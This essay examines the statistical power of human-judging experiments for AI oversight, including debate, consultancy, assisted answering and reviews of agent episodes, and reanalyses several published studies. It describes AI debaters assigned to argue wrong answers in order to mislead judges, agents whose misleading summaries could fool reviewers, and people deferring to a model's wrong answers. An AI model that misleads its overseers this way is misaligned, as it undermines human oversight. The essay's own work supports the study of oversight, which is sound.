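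Debate also had little or no room to improve on consultancy in the pilots, because consultancy accuracy was already 90% to 100%. Across both pilots, judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies, but this difference (p = 0.34) does not show that debate made judges less accurate.

The project's author does not count the pilots as evidence against debate. They were partly meant to test whether an AI consultant could fool a non-expert, and it rarely could. GPT-4 Turbo argued vaguely, while Claude 3 Opus sometimes switched to the correct side and refused to help when its instructions suggested misleading the judge. On harder questions, the models defending the right answer also made mistakes. The group dropped the experiment in that form, and the author suggests future work would first need models that can argue persuasively for wrong answers.

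## Khan and colleagues: AI debaters and paid judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used only AI debaters, which let them collect far more judgments than the New York University study. They drew hard questions from the same dataset and again hid the story from the judge. GPT-4-Turbo made all the arguments. It wrote 16 versions of each, and a copy of the model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive. Every session ran for three rounds, with the same total word limit in both conditions.

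The researchers recruited 30 people through the annotation platform Pareto, paid them $35 an hour, and kept 21 after two weeks of training and testing. They dropped people who often disagreed with the others or explained their decisions poorly. They did not select judges by accuracy, since they wanted a method that works without an answer key.

The test batch had 47 questions, each from a different story, and produced 953 judgments over four weeks. Each judge answered any given question only once, in one of four protocols. In static debate and static consultancy, the judge read a finished transcript. For static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the consultant in the judge's place. In the interactive versions, the judge could ask questions between rounds.

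Including training and pilots, the study collected 6,476 judgments and took over a thousand hours of judges' time, or roughly ten minutes per judgment. At 20 hours per review, a thousand hours would cover 50 reviews of long agent episodes.

Judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. In a separate batch of 24 questions and 480 judgments, they saw only the question and the two answers, and were right 60% of the time. Michael and colleagues found the same 10-point advantage for debate with human debaters, but no advantage with AI debaters.

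Khan and colleagues report p = 0.001 for the static comparison and p = 0.048 for the interactive one. Their appendix describes a roughly equal split between protocols, which gives about 238 judgments in each. Those p-values would correspond to gaps of about 12 and 7 points in an ordinary test that treats judgments as independent.

### Why 953 judgments are worth fewer than 953

Some questions are harder than others for all judges. Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every wrong judgment and found that in 26% of the debate errors, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Many judges will get such a question wrong, so after five have done so, a sixth wrong judgment adds little information.

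The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike two judgments of the same question are. At zero they are independent, and at 1 all judges of a question are right or all are wrong. Suppose m people judge a question and each judgment has variance v. The sum of their scores has variance mv from the individual judgments, plus ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

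(v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is what the variance would be if the judgments were independent. The factor in brackets is the design effect, the multiple by which correlation increases that variance. The MDE rises with the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent judgments that would give the same precision. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, use the same factor for medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment.

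The study's voting experiments allow a rough estimate of ρ. If judges erred independently 12% of the time, a majority of five would be right on 98.6% of questions. If difficulty follows a beta distribution, a common assumption for data like these, this falls to about 96% with ρ = 0.1 and about 94% with ρ = 0.2. Khan and colleagues' best voting schemes reached 95% to 98% in debates. Those schemes gave confident judges more weight, which should raise accuracy, so a ρ of 0.1 to 0.2 seems plausible. The estimate is rough because, with 47 questions, one more error changes the voting result by 2 points.

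Each question received about 5 judgments in each protocol and 20 in total.

| ρ | Design effect, 5 per question | Effective size of 238 judgments | Design effect, 20 per question | Effective size of 953 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 238 | 1.0 | 953 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 170 | 2.9 | 329 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 132 | 4.8 | 199 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 108 | 6.7 | 142 |

As the number of judges grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of questions divided by ρ. If ρ is 0.2, 47 questions can never provide more information than 235 independent judgments.

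The researchers generated a new transcript for every judgment, which lowered ρ because a weak argument in one debate could mislead only one judge. But they also removed the judges who disagreed most with the rest, which probably raised ρ by making the remaining judgments more alike.

### When judges and questions both vary

The simple design effect does not account for the correlation among each judge's many judgments, which arises because judges differ in skill. It also does not account for the fact that every protocol used the same questions. A hard question lowered accuracy in both debate and consultancy, so part of its effect cancels in the difference between the two accuracies.

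Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, work out the statistics for experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of items, such as words or faces. Psychologists often average over the items and treat only the people as a sample. That produces too many false positives if researchers claim the result would hold for other items.

One of their designs closely resembles this study: every person responds to every item once, and the condition for each pairing varies from person to person. With Q questions, J judges and N judgments split evenly between two conditions, their formula amounts to

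variance of the measured gain = a²/Q + b²/J + 4s²/N

Here a is the standard deviation of the true gain across questions, b is its standard deviation across judges, and s² is the remaining variance of a single judgment. Question difficulty and judge skill drop out because both conditions share them, but debate may still help more on some questions than on others, or help some judges more.

Adding judges shrinks the second and third terms toward zero but leaves a²/Q unchanged, so the MDE cannot fall below about 2.8a/√Q. If a, the standard deviation of the gain across questions, is 20 points, the MDE with 47 questions is at least about 8 points, even with unlimited judges.

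The limit is usually stricter when each item appears in only one condition, because differences in difficulty no longer cancel. In an example from Judd and colleagues, the effect is half a standard deviation and the items account for 30% of the variance. By their formula, power levels off near 70% with 32 items and near 20% with 8, however many people take part. They cite one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, also warn that with too few items the required number of participants can become infinite.

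Some work on AI evaluation seems to recommend the opposite. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of human ratings, comparisons between two AI models could be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings of each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also favors more ratings per item, along with metrics sensitive to how the ratings are distributed. This suits studies of how people's opinions of an item differ, which need many ratings of that item. But judge accuracy is just the proportion of judgments that match a known answer, and in the formula above, spreading the same number of judgments over more questions never makes the estimate less precise.

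### Which of the study's results hold up

The static comparison is fairly secure. Its p-value corresponds to a gap of 3.3 standard errors, so it would stay significant with a design effect of up to 2.8. With 5 judgments per question, ρ could be as high as 0.45, even ignoring the benefit of using the same questions in both conditions.

The interactive comparison is much more fragile, at 1.98 standard errors against a threshold of 1.96. A design effect of just 1.02 would make it non-significant. Whether the correction is that large depends on the questions. If ρ is 0.2 and the gain varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the precision gained because question difficulty cancels out roughly offsets the uncertainty added by the varying gain, and the p-value barely changes. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the p-value rises above 0.1.

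The gain may vary because the questions that make debate difficult are probably not the ones that make consultancy difficult. Answers that were hard to demonstrate with quotations contributed to 26% of errors in debates but only 5% in consultancies, where judges mostly failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer.

A reader who only wants to know whether interactive debate helped on these 47 questions can ignore this variation and treat p = 0.048 as a reasonable summary. But the study is interesting because debate might help with questions nobody has tried yet, and the interactive result alone is weak evidence that it would.

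The broader finding that debate beats consultancy is much stronger. Pooling the static and interactive sessions gives a 10-point gap of about 4.1 standard errors, which would remain statistically significant with a design effect of 4.4. Khan and colleagues also compared the two methods in six earlier batches, using 128 other questions. Debate did better in all six batches, which directly addresses the worry that the test questions happened to suit debate. The batches are not perfect replications, since they used the same judges and the researchers kept changing the debaters' instructions. Consultants also didn't get the same word allowance as debaters until the fifth batch.

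The 28-point gap between debate and unaided judging remains statistically significant after almost any correction. The two figures come from different questions, so differences in difficulty do not cancel out. But even in the extreme case where ρ is 1 and the data amount to 47 judgments against 24, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors.

The researchers' conclusion that letting the judge ask questions does not improve accuracy is less certain. Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates, but if all the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 6 points in either direction, so interaction could still add 4 or 5 points.

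Correcting for correlated judgments cannot establish whether debate helps with other kinds of tasks. In earlier tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that debate did not help when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

### Ten reviewers, 30 episodes

The same arithmetic applies to the team with 30 long agent episodes per condition. Suppose it finds ten reviewers who each judge all 30 episodes in the unaided condition. At 20 hours per review, their 300 judgments take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, but the sample is still only 30 episodes. If those episodes contain unusually obvious mistakes, all ten reviewers will score well.

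The correlation could easily be higher than in the debate study, where each judge of a question saw a different transcript. Reviewers of an agent episode all read the same record, so an error buried in it or a misleading summary by the agent can fool all of them.

The table assumes that the team also collects ten reviews per episode in the aided condition, which uses a separate set of 30 episodes. Unaided accuracy is 60%. Differences in reviewers' skill would make the figures somewhat worse.

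| ρ | Effective judgments per condition, 10 reviews per episode | MDE (points) | Effective judgments per condition, unlimited reviews | MDE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 11 | no limit | no minimum |
| 0.1 | 158 | 15 | 300 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 81 | 20 | 100 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 24 | 60 | 23 |

With one review per episode, the MDE was 31 points. If ρ is 0.3, ten reviews per episode reduce it to 20 points at ten times the cost, and further reviews could lower it by at most another 2 points. Treating all 300 judgments as independent would give an MDE of 11 points, but many useless assistants would then appear effective or harmful.

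Hemming and colleagues offer a quick check for this situation, which is to multiply the sample size needed per condition with independent observations by ρ. If the result exceeds the number of clusters available in each condition, collecting more data per cluster will not be enough. In their example, a trial of breastfeeding support had 20 midwifery teams per condition and would have needed 385 women in each, if observations were independent, to detect a rise from 40% to 50%. With ρ = 0.07 the product is 27, more than the 20 teams available, so the trial could not reliably detect that rise however many women it recruited. The smallest improvement it could detect was 12 percentage points.

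For the agent study, detecting a rise from 60% to 75% takes 152 independent judgments per condition. If ρ is 0.3, the product of 152 and ρ is about 46, so the team would need more than 46 episodes in each condition however many reviewers it hired. It could instead use the same 30 episodes in both conditions, with different reviewers in each, so that the episodes' difficulty cancels out. But if the assistant's benefit varied from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 20 points, even unlimited reviewers could not bring the MDE below about 10 points.

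## Debate with judges who hold prior beliefs: main effects and subgroups

Judges in the story-based debates had no opinion about the answer until they heard the arguments, but people already have opinions on many questions. Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views, and the other half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

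Judges first said whether a claim was true or false. They then read three rounds of a debate or a consultancy and judged the claim again. GPT-4o made all the arguments and answered the judges' questions. The study used 121 claims.

| Judges | Debate sessions | Accuracy before and after debate | Consultancy sessions | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's gain over consultancy (points) |
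|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 448 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 448 | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Mainstream | 232 | 64.2% → 71.1% | 227 | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Skeptical | 216 | 62.0% → 69.0% | 221 | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |

The usual formula gives an MDE of about 9 points for the overall comparison. The observed gain of 10.1 points is 3.2 standard errors from zero, and it would stay significant with a design effect of up to 2.6.

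The order of the sessions is a bigger worry than the sample size. All 68 judges did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of the 10 points may therefore come from better or more practiced judges. Accuracy before the arguments was only 1.8 points higher in the debate sessions, which is reassuring, but careful judges might do better only once they have arguments to weigh.

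One way to allow for different starting points is to compare the changes in accuracy. Accuracy rose by 6.9 points in debates and fell by 1.3 in consultancies, a difference of 8.3 points when calculated from unrounded figures. This comparison is less precise than the simple comparison, with a standard error of 3.7 points instead of 3.2, and the p-value rises from about 0.002 to about 0.03. Subtracting the first judgment reduces noise only if it predicts the second one well. Here judges changed their answers in 26% of debates and 37% of consultancies, so the subtraction added more noise than it removed.

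### What the skeptical judges' result can rule out

Each belief group has about half the sessions, so its MDE is about 1.4 times as large: 13 points for mainstream judges and 12 for skeptical ones. The 15.2-point gain among mainstream judges is clearly significant. The 4.7-point gain among skeptical judges is not. (The paper gives p = 0.2 for it in the text and p < 0.01 in a figure caption. An ordinary two-sided test on the session counts gives about 0.3.)

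The standard error for the skeptical judges is 4.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from −4 to +14. A true gain of zero lies 1.0 standard errors below the estimate and a true gain of 10 points lies 1.2 above it, so the data fit both about equally well, and they fit a true gain of 5 points almost perfectly. Such a study would find no significant gain 95% of the time if debate gave skeptics no benefit, 80% of the time if the benefit were 5 points, and 38% of the time if it were 10.

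The gain from debate is significant for mainstream judges and not for the other group, but this doesn't show that debate helps mainstream judges more. Gains of 15 and 5 points can easily come from the same true gain of 10. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this mistaken inference among the reasons why so many studies seem to find that an effect depends on the group. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* recommends testing the difference between the gains, called an interaction, rather than testing each subgroup separately.

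Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate helps mainstream judges more. In their model, the odds ratio that measures debate's advantage was 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges as for the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13). The two groups' gains differ by 10.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.3. The true difference would have to be about 18 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that mainstream judges benefit more, and no better evidence that both groups benefit equally.

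In both groups, judges were 6.9 points more accurate after debate than before it, so these figures don't suggest that skeptical judges got less out of debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because their accuracy fell by 7.5 points after consultancy, while skeptical judges' accuracy rose by 5.0 points.

### Why an interaction needs four or sixteen times the sample

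If a study splits N judgments, each with variance v, evenly between two conditions, the standard error of the gain is 2√(v/N). To compare the gains of two equally large groups of judges, the study has to divide the same judgments into four cells of N/4. The difference between the gains combines the noise of all four:

√(4 × v/(N/4)) = 4√(v/N)

The standard error of a difference between gains is twice that of a single gain, so the MDE is also twice as large. Because the MDE is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference takes four times as many judgments as detecting a single gain of the same size. If the difference is half as large as the gain, detecting it takes sixteen times as many.

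*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) shows that a study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size. The interaction estimates that do reach significance overstate the true interaction more than threefold on average.

The sixteenfold rule assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. In a 2023 follow-up to the same post, Gelman works through a treatment with an average effect of 20. If the effect is 15 in one group and 25 in the other, the rule applies. If the effects are 10 and 30, four times the sample is enough, and if they are 0 and 40, the original sample is enough. Some commenters on the two posts saw no general reason to expect interactions to be half the size of main effects. Gelman answers that the ratio is a starting point to adjust for each application.

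In the COVID-19 study, the estimated difference between the gains is about as large as the overall gain, so the factor of four applies. Detecting a true difference of 10.4 points with 80% power would take about 2,600 sessions instead of 896. At 11 minutes per session, that is around 480 hours of judging instead of 160. A 5-point difference would take over 11,000 sessions.

Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* that researchers often choose a sample size for the main effect and then also report effects they would expect to be smaller. A team with 30 long episodes per condition would face this problem if it wanted to know whether an assistant helps more with coding episodes than with web research. It would have 15 episodes of each kind per condition, and the simple formula gives an MDE of about 70 points for the difference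 between the two effects.

### One debate per judge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human decisions from five experiments. Each judge took part in only one session, so no judge's habits could affect several data points. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing. Judges first gave a general belief, for example about whether supersonic aircraft exist, and the researchers kept the numbers of judges with correct and incorrect beliefs roughly equal. Judges then chose between two specific statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

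In one experiment, the final question was about a different statement on the same topic, to test whether the benefit of a debate transfers.

| Condition | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 | 1.0 |
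| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | – | 1.0 |

For the first two rows, the researchers used McNemar's test, which uses only the judges who changed their answers. If debate had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as 4 to 19 would be rare. The standard error of a before-and-after gain is roughly √(c/n), where c is the share of judges who changed their answers. For debate, c is 25% and the standard error is 5 points, which gives an MDE of about 15 points. More judges changed their answers in consultancy, so its MDE is about 20 points. The 95% interval for consultancy runs from −17 to +12 points, so the data do not rule out a sizable benefit.

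A before-and-after gain has no comparison group, and the debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. A group that starts unusually low by chance tends to improve when asked again, even without an intervention. Consultancy can serve as the comparison, but the result depends on how the analysis treats starting accuracy. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, with a p-value of about 0.25 and an MDE of about 21. Comparing the changes instead gives a difference of 19 points and a p-value of about 0.03, but this counts the debate judges' entire starting disadvantage as part of debate's effect. A regression that adjusts for each judge's first answer is usually the best compromise, and it gives about 12 points with a p-value of about 0.09. None of these p-values is corrected for multiple tests. Debate probably did help, but the direct evidence that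 it beat consultancy is much weaker than the two published p-values suggest.

The transfer result is harder still to interpret. Because the first and last questions differed, the researchers tested the final accuracy of 58.4% against 50%. With 89 judges, that test has 80% power only if true accuracy is at least about 65%. The researchers also note that judges were almost equally accurate on the debated question and the related one, and take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. But their interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, which includes the gap of about 8 points that a complete failure to transfer would produce.

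Judges who began with the wrong general belief gained 24 points from debate, while those who began with the right one gained 9. Carro and colleagues sensibly call such patterns descriptive, because no change within a belief group was significant after correction. The groups had 45 and 47 judges, and the wrong-belief group started at 20%, so it had far more room to improve.

The researchers had planned for an interaction and calculated that they needed at least 200 participants across the five experiments, assuming an effect that is "medium" by the conventions of psychology. For right-or-wrong judgments near 50% accuracy, a medium interaction between two conditions and two groups means that one group's gain exceeds the other's by 50 percentage points. It is better to state MDEs in percentage points, because a standardized label can make it hard to see how extreme an assumption is.

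### What correcting for several comparisons costs

With ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 40%. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% among the tests, so each of ten tests must reach p < 0.005. Carro and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni version within and across their protocols. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected p-value comes out lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. Holm–Bonferroni controls false alarms as well as Bonferroni does and loses less power.

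The corrections raised the p-value for the 4-to-19 split among debate judges from about 0.003 to 0.028, and the p-value for the related questions from about 0.14 to 1.0. In another experiment, debate raised the accuracy of 127 judges from 52% to 63% before they discussed the question in groups. An ordinary test of this difference gives p ≈ 0.01, but the published value, which also allows for judges sharing a discussion room, is 0.118.

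A stricter significance threshold increases the multiplier in the MDE. The table uses the Bonferroni correction, a 60% baseline and 80% power for each comparison.

| Number of tests | Threshold for each | Multiplier | MDE, 448 per condition | MDE, 220 per condition | MDE, 30 per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.80 | 9 | 13 | 31 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 3.08 | 10 | 14 | 33 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 3.42 | 11 | 15 | 36 |
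| 10 | 0.005 | 3.65 | 12 | 16 | 38 |

Correcting for ten tests raises the MDE by about 30% in the simple formula, so keeping the same MDE would require about 70% more judgments. Studying subgroups raises the MDE more, because comparing the gains in two halves of the sample doubles it before any correction.

These figures describe the power to detect one particular effect, which Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler (2019) call marginal power in *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons in the analysis*. They distinguish it from disjunctive power, the probability of detecting at least one real effect among several. A study testing whether any of five assistants works can have good disjunctive power and still miss most of the ones that work. With tens of episodes, it makes more sense to name one main comparison in advance, test it at the full 5% significance level, and treat the rest as exploratory.

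### Human judges and weaker AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, which made over 75,000 decisions across all the experiments. These are the results for models that received no instructions about what to believe, with about 200 judgments for each of the larger models:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
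| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

GPT-5.2's gain was about a third of the human gain but was still significant, because the model changed only 15 of its 198 answers and 13 of those changes were corrections. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed. The small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma) all lost accuracy, but only Gemma's loss was significant.

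The difference between people and models is statistically clear for some models. The human gain exceeds Claude Sonnet 4's change by 23 points, or about four standard errors. But the models began with most answers right, probably because the facts were in their training data, so they had less to gain and more to lose. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. They also tried to make the comparison more equal by instructing models to hold a true or false general belief. Under these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one, whereas people with false beliefs improved.

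The small models' losses partly reflect a bias towards the argument presented first. After debate, Gemma was right 68% of the time when the correct argument came first and 27% when it came second. Weaker AI judges are therefore doubtful stand-ins for people. However, Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when given their human judges' backgrounds and beliefs, reached 78.5% accuracy in debates, compared with 70.1% for the people.

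## Assisted question answering: a large early gain and a later null result

In assisted judging, the AI system tries to give the right answer rather than argue for an assigned one, as AI debaters do. Bowman and colleagues ran an early test in which people answered multiple-choice questions both alone and while chatting with an AI assistant from Anthropic. One task used exam questions from many academic and professional subjects. The other used the same collection of stories as the New York University debates, but here people could see the story and had five minutes to answer, which is too short to read 5,000 words.

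| Task | Assistant alone | People alone | People with assistant | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 57% | 75% | 18 |
| Timed reading | 59% | 49% | 77% | 28 |

With more elaborate prompting the assistant alone reached 66% and 67%, still about 10 points below the people who used it.

Each task had five participants, and the researchers dropped one participant from each task. The remaining four each answered 100 questions per condition, with different questions in the two conditions, giving 400 judgments per condition. If all the judgments were independent, the MDE for the exam questions would be just under 10 points, and the observed gain would be 5.5 standard errors from zero.

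The four people answered the same questions, so the effective sample size is smaller. In the extreme case where all four are always right or wrong together, each condition has 100 independent judgments. The exam gain would still be 2.8 standard errors from zero and the reading gain 4.3, so the number of questions is adequate for gains this large.

### What four people can establish

It is harder to tell whether other people would gain as much. The participant dropped from the exam task scored 84% without help, while the other four averaged 57%. On timed reading, the dropped participant scored 89% and the others averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues dropped them because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the AI system, but they acknowledge that this makes it harder to notice people the assistant doesn't help. If both dropped participants had been included and had gained nothing,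 the average gains would have been 15 points on the exam and 23 on timed reading, instead of 18 and 28.

Each participant worked both with and without the assistant, which cancels out differences in skill but not differences in how much each person gains from it. If individual gains have a standard deviation of b, the average gain over J people has a standard error of at least b/√J, no matter how many questions they answer.

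With four people, the researchers also have to estimate b from only four numbers. A t-test accounts for this by raising the threshold for a significant gain from 1.96 standard errors to 3.18. For 80% power, the true gain must then be about 4.25 standard errors instead of 2.8.

The table compares two ways to collect 400 judgments per condition, at the accuracy levels in the exam task. It does not include the further uncertainty from people answering the same questions.

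| Standard deviation of true gains across people | MDE, 4 people with 100 questions each | MDE, 20 people with 20 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14 | 10 |
| 5 points | 18 | 10 |
| 10 points | 25 | 12 |
| 15 points | 35 | 14 |

If the assistant helps some people much more than others, an experiment with four people can reliably detect only a very large average gain. A test that counts only how many people improved could not reach significance, because even if all four improved, the p-value would be 0.125.

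By a t-test, the exam gain would be significant if the four measured gains had a standard deviation below about 11 points, and the timed reading gain would be significant if theirs was below about 18. All four participants scored above 71% with the assistant on both tasks. The experiment is good evidence that a chat assistant can help people like these a lot, but much weaker evidence that the typical gain is 18 points rather than, say, 10.

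The order of the conditions probably did not inflate the result. Everyone finished the assisted questions first and saw the correct answer after each one, so practice would have favored the unaided condition, though fatigue could have hurt it. Average accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted work, which suggests that people learned little.

Differences in skill matter far more when a separate group of people works in each condition. *Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, includes a group of ten people who answered 48 hard questions with web searches but no AI. Their accuracy ranged from 50% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points on 48 questions, so differences in skill account for a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. With four such people in each condition,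 the MDE would be about 24 points even if everyone answered an unlimited number of questions. A team with few reviewers should therefore have each of them work in both conditions, on different episodes.

### Where the early gain may have come from

Bowman and colleagues' participants reported questioning the assistant about specific facts, asking about each option separately, and restarting the conversation to see whether it contradicted itself. If these strategies produced the gain, people were catching the assistant's mistakes, and they might keep doing so with more capable systems.

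Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found instead that people who answered the exam questions correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. The pattern was stronger in an additional dataset that Bowman and colleagues had collected with a better model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer on the rest.

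A rough calculation supports this. Each exam question had four options, so a person who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the others would score 57%, as the participants did on their own. Suppose that person instead accepted the assistant's answer on the unknown 57% of questions, and the assistant was right on 57% of those. Accuracy would be

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

which is what people achieved with the assistant. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the assistant does as well on the questions they don't know as on the others. Both assumptions are generous.

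The transcripts cannot settle the matter, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But the simple strategy is enough to explain the entire exam gain, and it would stop working once the AI system knew everything its judges knew.

On the reading task, by contrast, the same calculation predicts 72%, below the 77% that people reached, and conversation length had no relation to accuracy. Participants said they asked the assistant for quotations and then searched the story for them. That is closer to real checking and to what a reviewer would do with an agent's record.

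### The null result with 192 people

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment, with questions chosen so that people would know few of the answers. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered once on their own, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew that the model was usually right. When asked directly, it correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions.

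Before the conversation, half of the participants also read an argument the model had written for each option. The researchers hoped this would make people less inclined to accept the model's first answer.

Participants were right 55% of the time on their own. After the conversation, those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who had not were right 69% of the time. The researchers found no significant benefit from the arguments.

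Each group made 384 judgments. With a 69% baseline, the MDE is about 9 points if the judgments are independent, and about 10 if the intraclass correlation among one person's four answers is 0.1. The observed gap of 4 points has a standard error of 3.3 and a 95% interval from about −2 to +10. The data are therefore evidence against a gain of much more than 10 points or a loss of more than 2. They are compatible with a gain of 5 or 8 points, which would be worth having from an intervention that only adds two paragraphs of text.

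The study was not designed mainly for this comparison. Its power analysis was for a test of whether people with the model would be more accurate than the model alone, and it gave 85% power to detect a small effect, about 4 points. That test can use all 192 people and compares their accuracy with a fixed 75%. If the arguments raised accuracy by 4 points, the study would find a significant difference between the two groups only about a quarter of the time.

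On the question it was designed to answer, the study found that people who chatted with the model were right 71% of the time overall. This was significantly worse than the model's 75%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

### A more precise null result

The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* was far larger. Each of 106 freelancers received 48 questions from similar subjects, along with GPT-4's answers and reasoning. GPT-4 was again right on three-quarters of the questions. Participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of the participants also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Each participant earned at least $840, for a total of about $90,000 before bonuses.

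Participants who received the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not (p = 0.19). The researchers had planned for 90% power to detect a gain of about 8 points, which is consistent with an expected standard deviation of around 13 points between people. The actual standard deviations in the two groups were only 6 and 4, which lowers the MDE to about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −3 to +1 points, so the list is very unlikely to have raised average accuracy on these questions by more than a point.

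The spread was so small because most people ended up agreeing with GPT-4, and anyone who always agrees with it scores exactly 75%. This agreement made the experiment more precise, but it also makes oversight fail. After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. One participant explained that the AI had to be correct because nothing in the research had specifically contradicted it.

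This null result is weak evidence about better forms of help. Experts who reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

The results also don't rule out an effect of seeing GPT-4's answer. The ten people who worked without AI also averaged 73%, but their scores varied so much that the comparison has an MDE of about 12 points, and they were not part of the random assignment.

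### Dilution when most of the work is sound

In the experiment with 192 people, participants who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate in one situation, when the model's answer was wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs replication, but it makes sense. If judges are initially inclined to agree with the AI, help can correct them only when the AI is wrong.

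Each person saw just one question that the model got wrong, so each group made 96 such judgments, and 72 of the 192 were correct. With those numbers, an ordinary test gives a p-value below 0.001 only if the groups differ by at least 23 points. But a 23-point gain on a quarter of the questions raises overall accuracy by only about 6 points, which is below the study's MDE of 9. An effect that was clear among the model's mistakes was therefore too small to detect reliably in overall accuracy.

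Even the 72 correct answers overstate how often people caught an error, because in 20 of those conversations the model switched to the right answer by itself. The researchers counted 40 in which the participant got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its various replies, or both.

The same dilution affects any experiment on work that is mostly sound. If f is the share of flawed episodes, then

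overall gain = f × (rise in flawed episodes caught) + (1 − f) × (change in sound episodes approved)

Suppose 20% of episodes are flawed, and an assistant raises the share of flawed episodes that reviewers catch from 50% to 80%. If reviewers' accuracy on sound episodes stays the same, overall accuracy rises by 0.2 × 30 = 6 percentage points.

A starting point of 50% is realistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), which tests an AI system for assessing teaching videos, experts checked output in which the researchers had planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors overall (29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest) and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct output.

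The next table shows how many episodes per condition a study needs for 80% power when it measures overall accuracy and when it measures only the detection of flawed work. It assumes that reviewers approve 90% of sound episodes in both conditions and that the assistant raises detection from 50% to 80%.

| Share of episodes that are flawed | Gain in overall accuracy (points) | Episodes needed, overall accuracy | Episodes needed, detection only |
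|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 120 | 80 |
| 20% | 6 | 550 | 195 |
| 10% | 3 | 1,900 | 390 |

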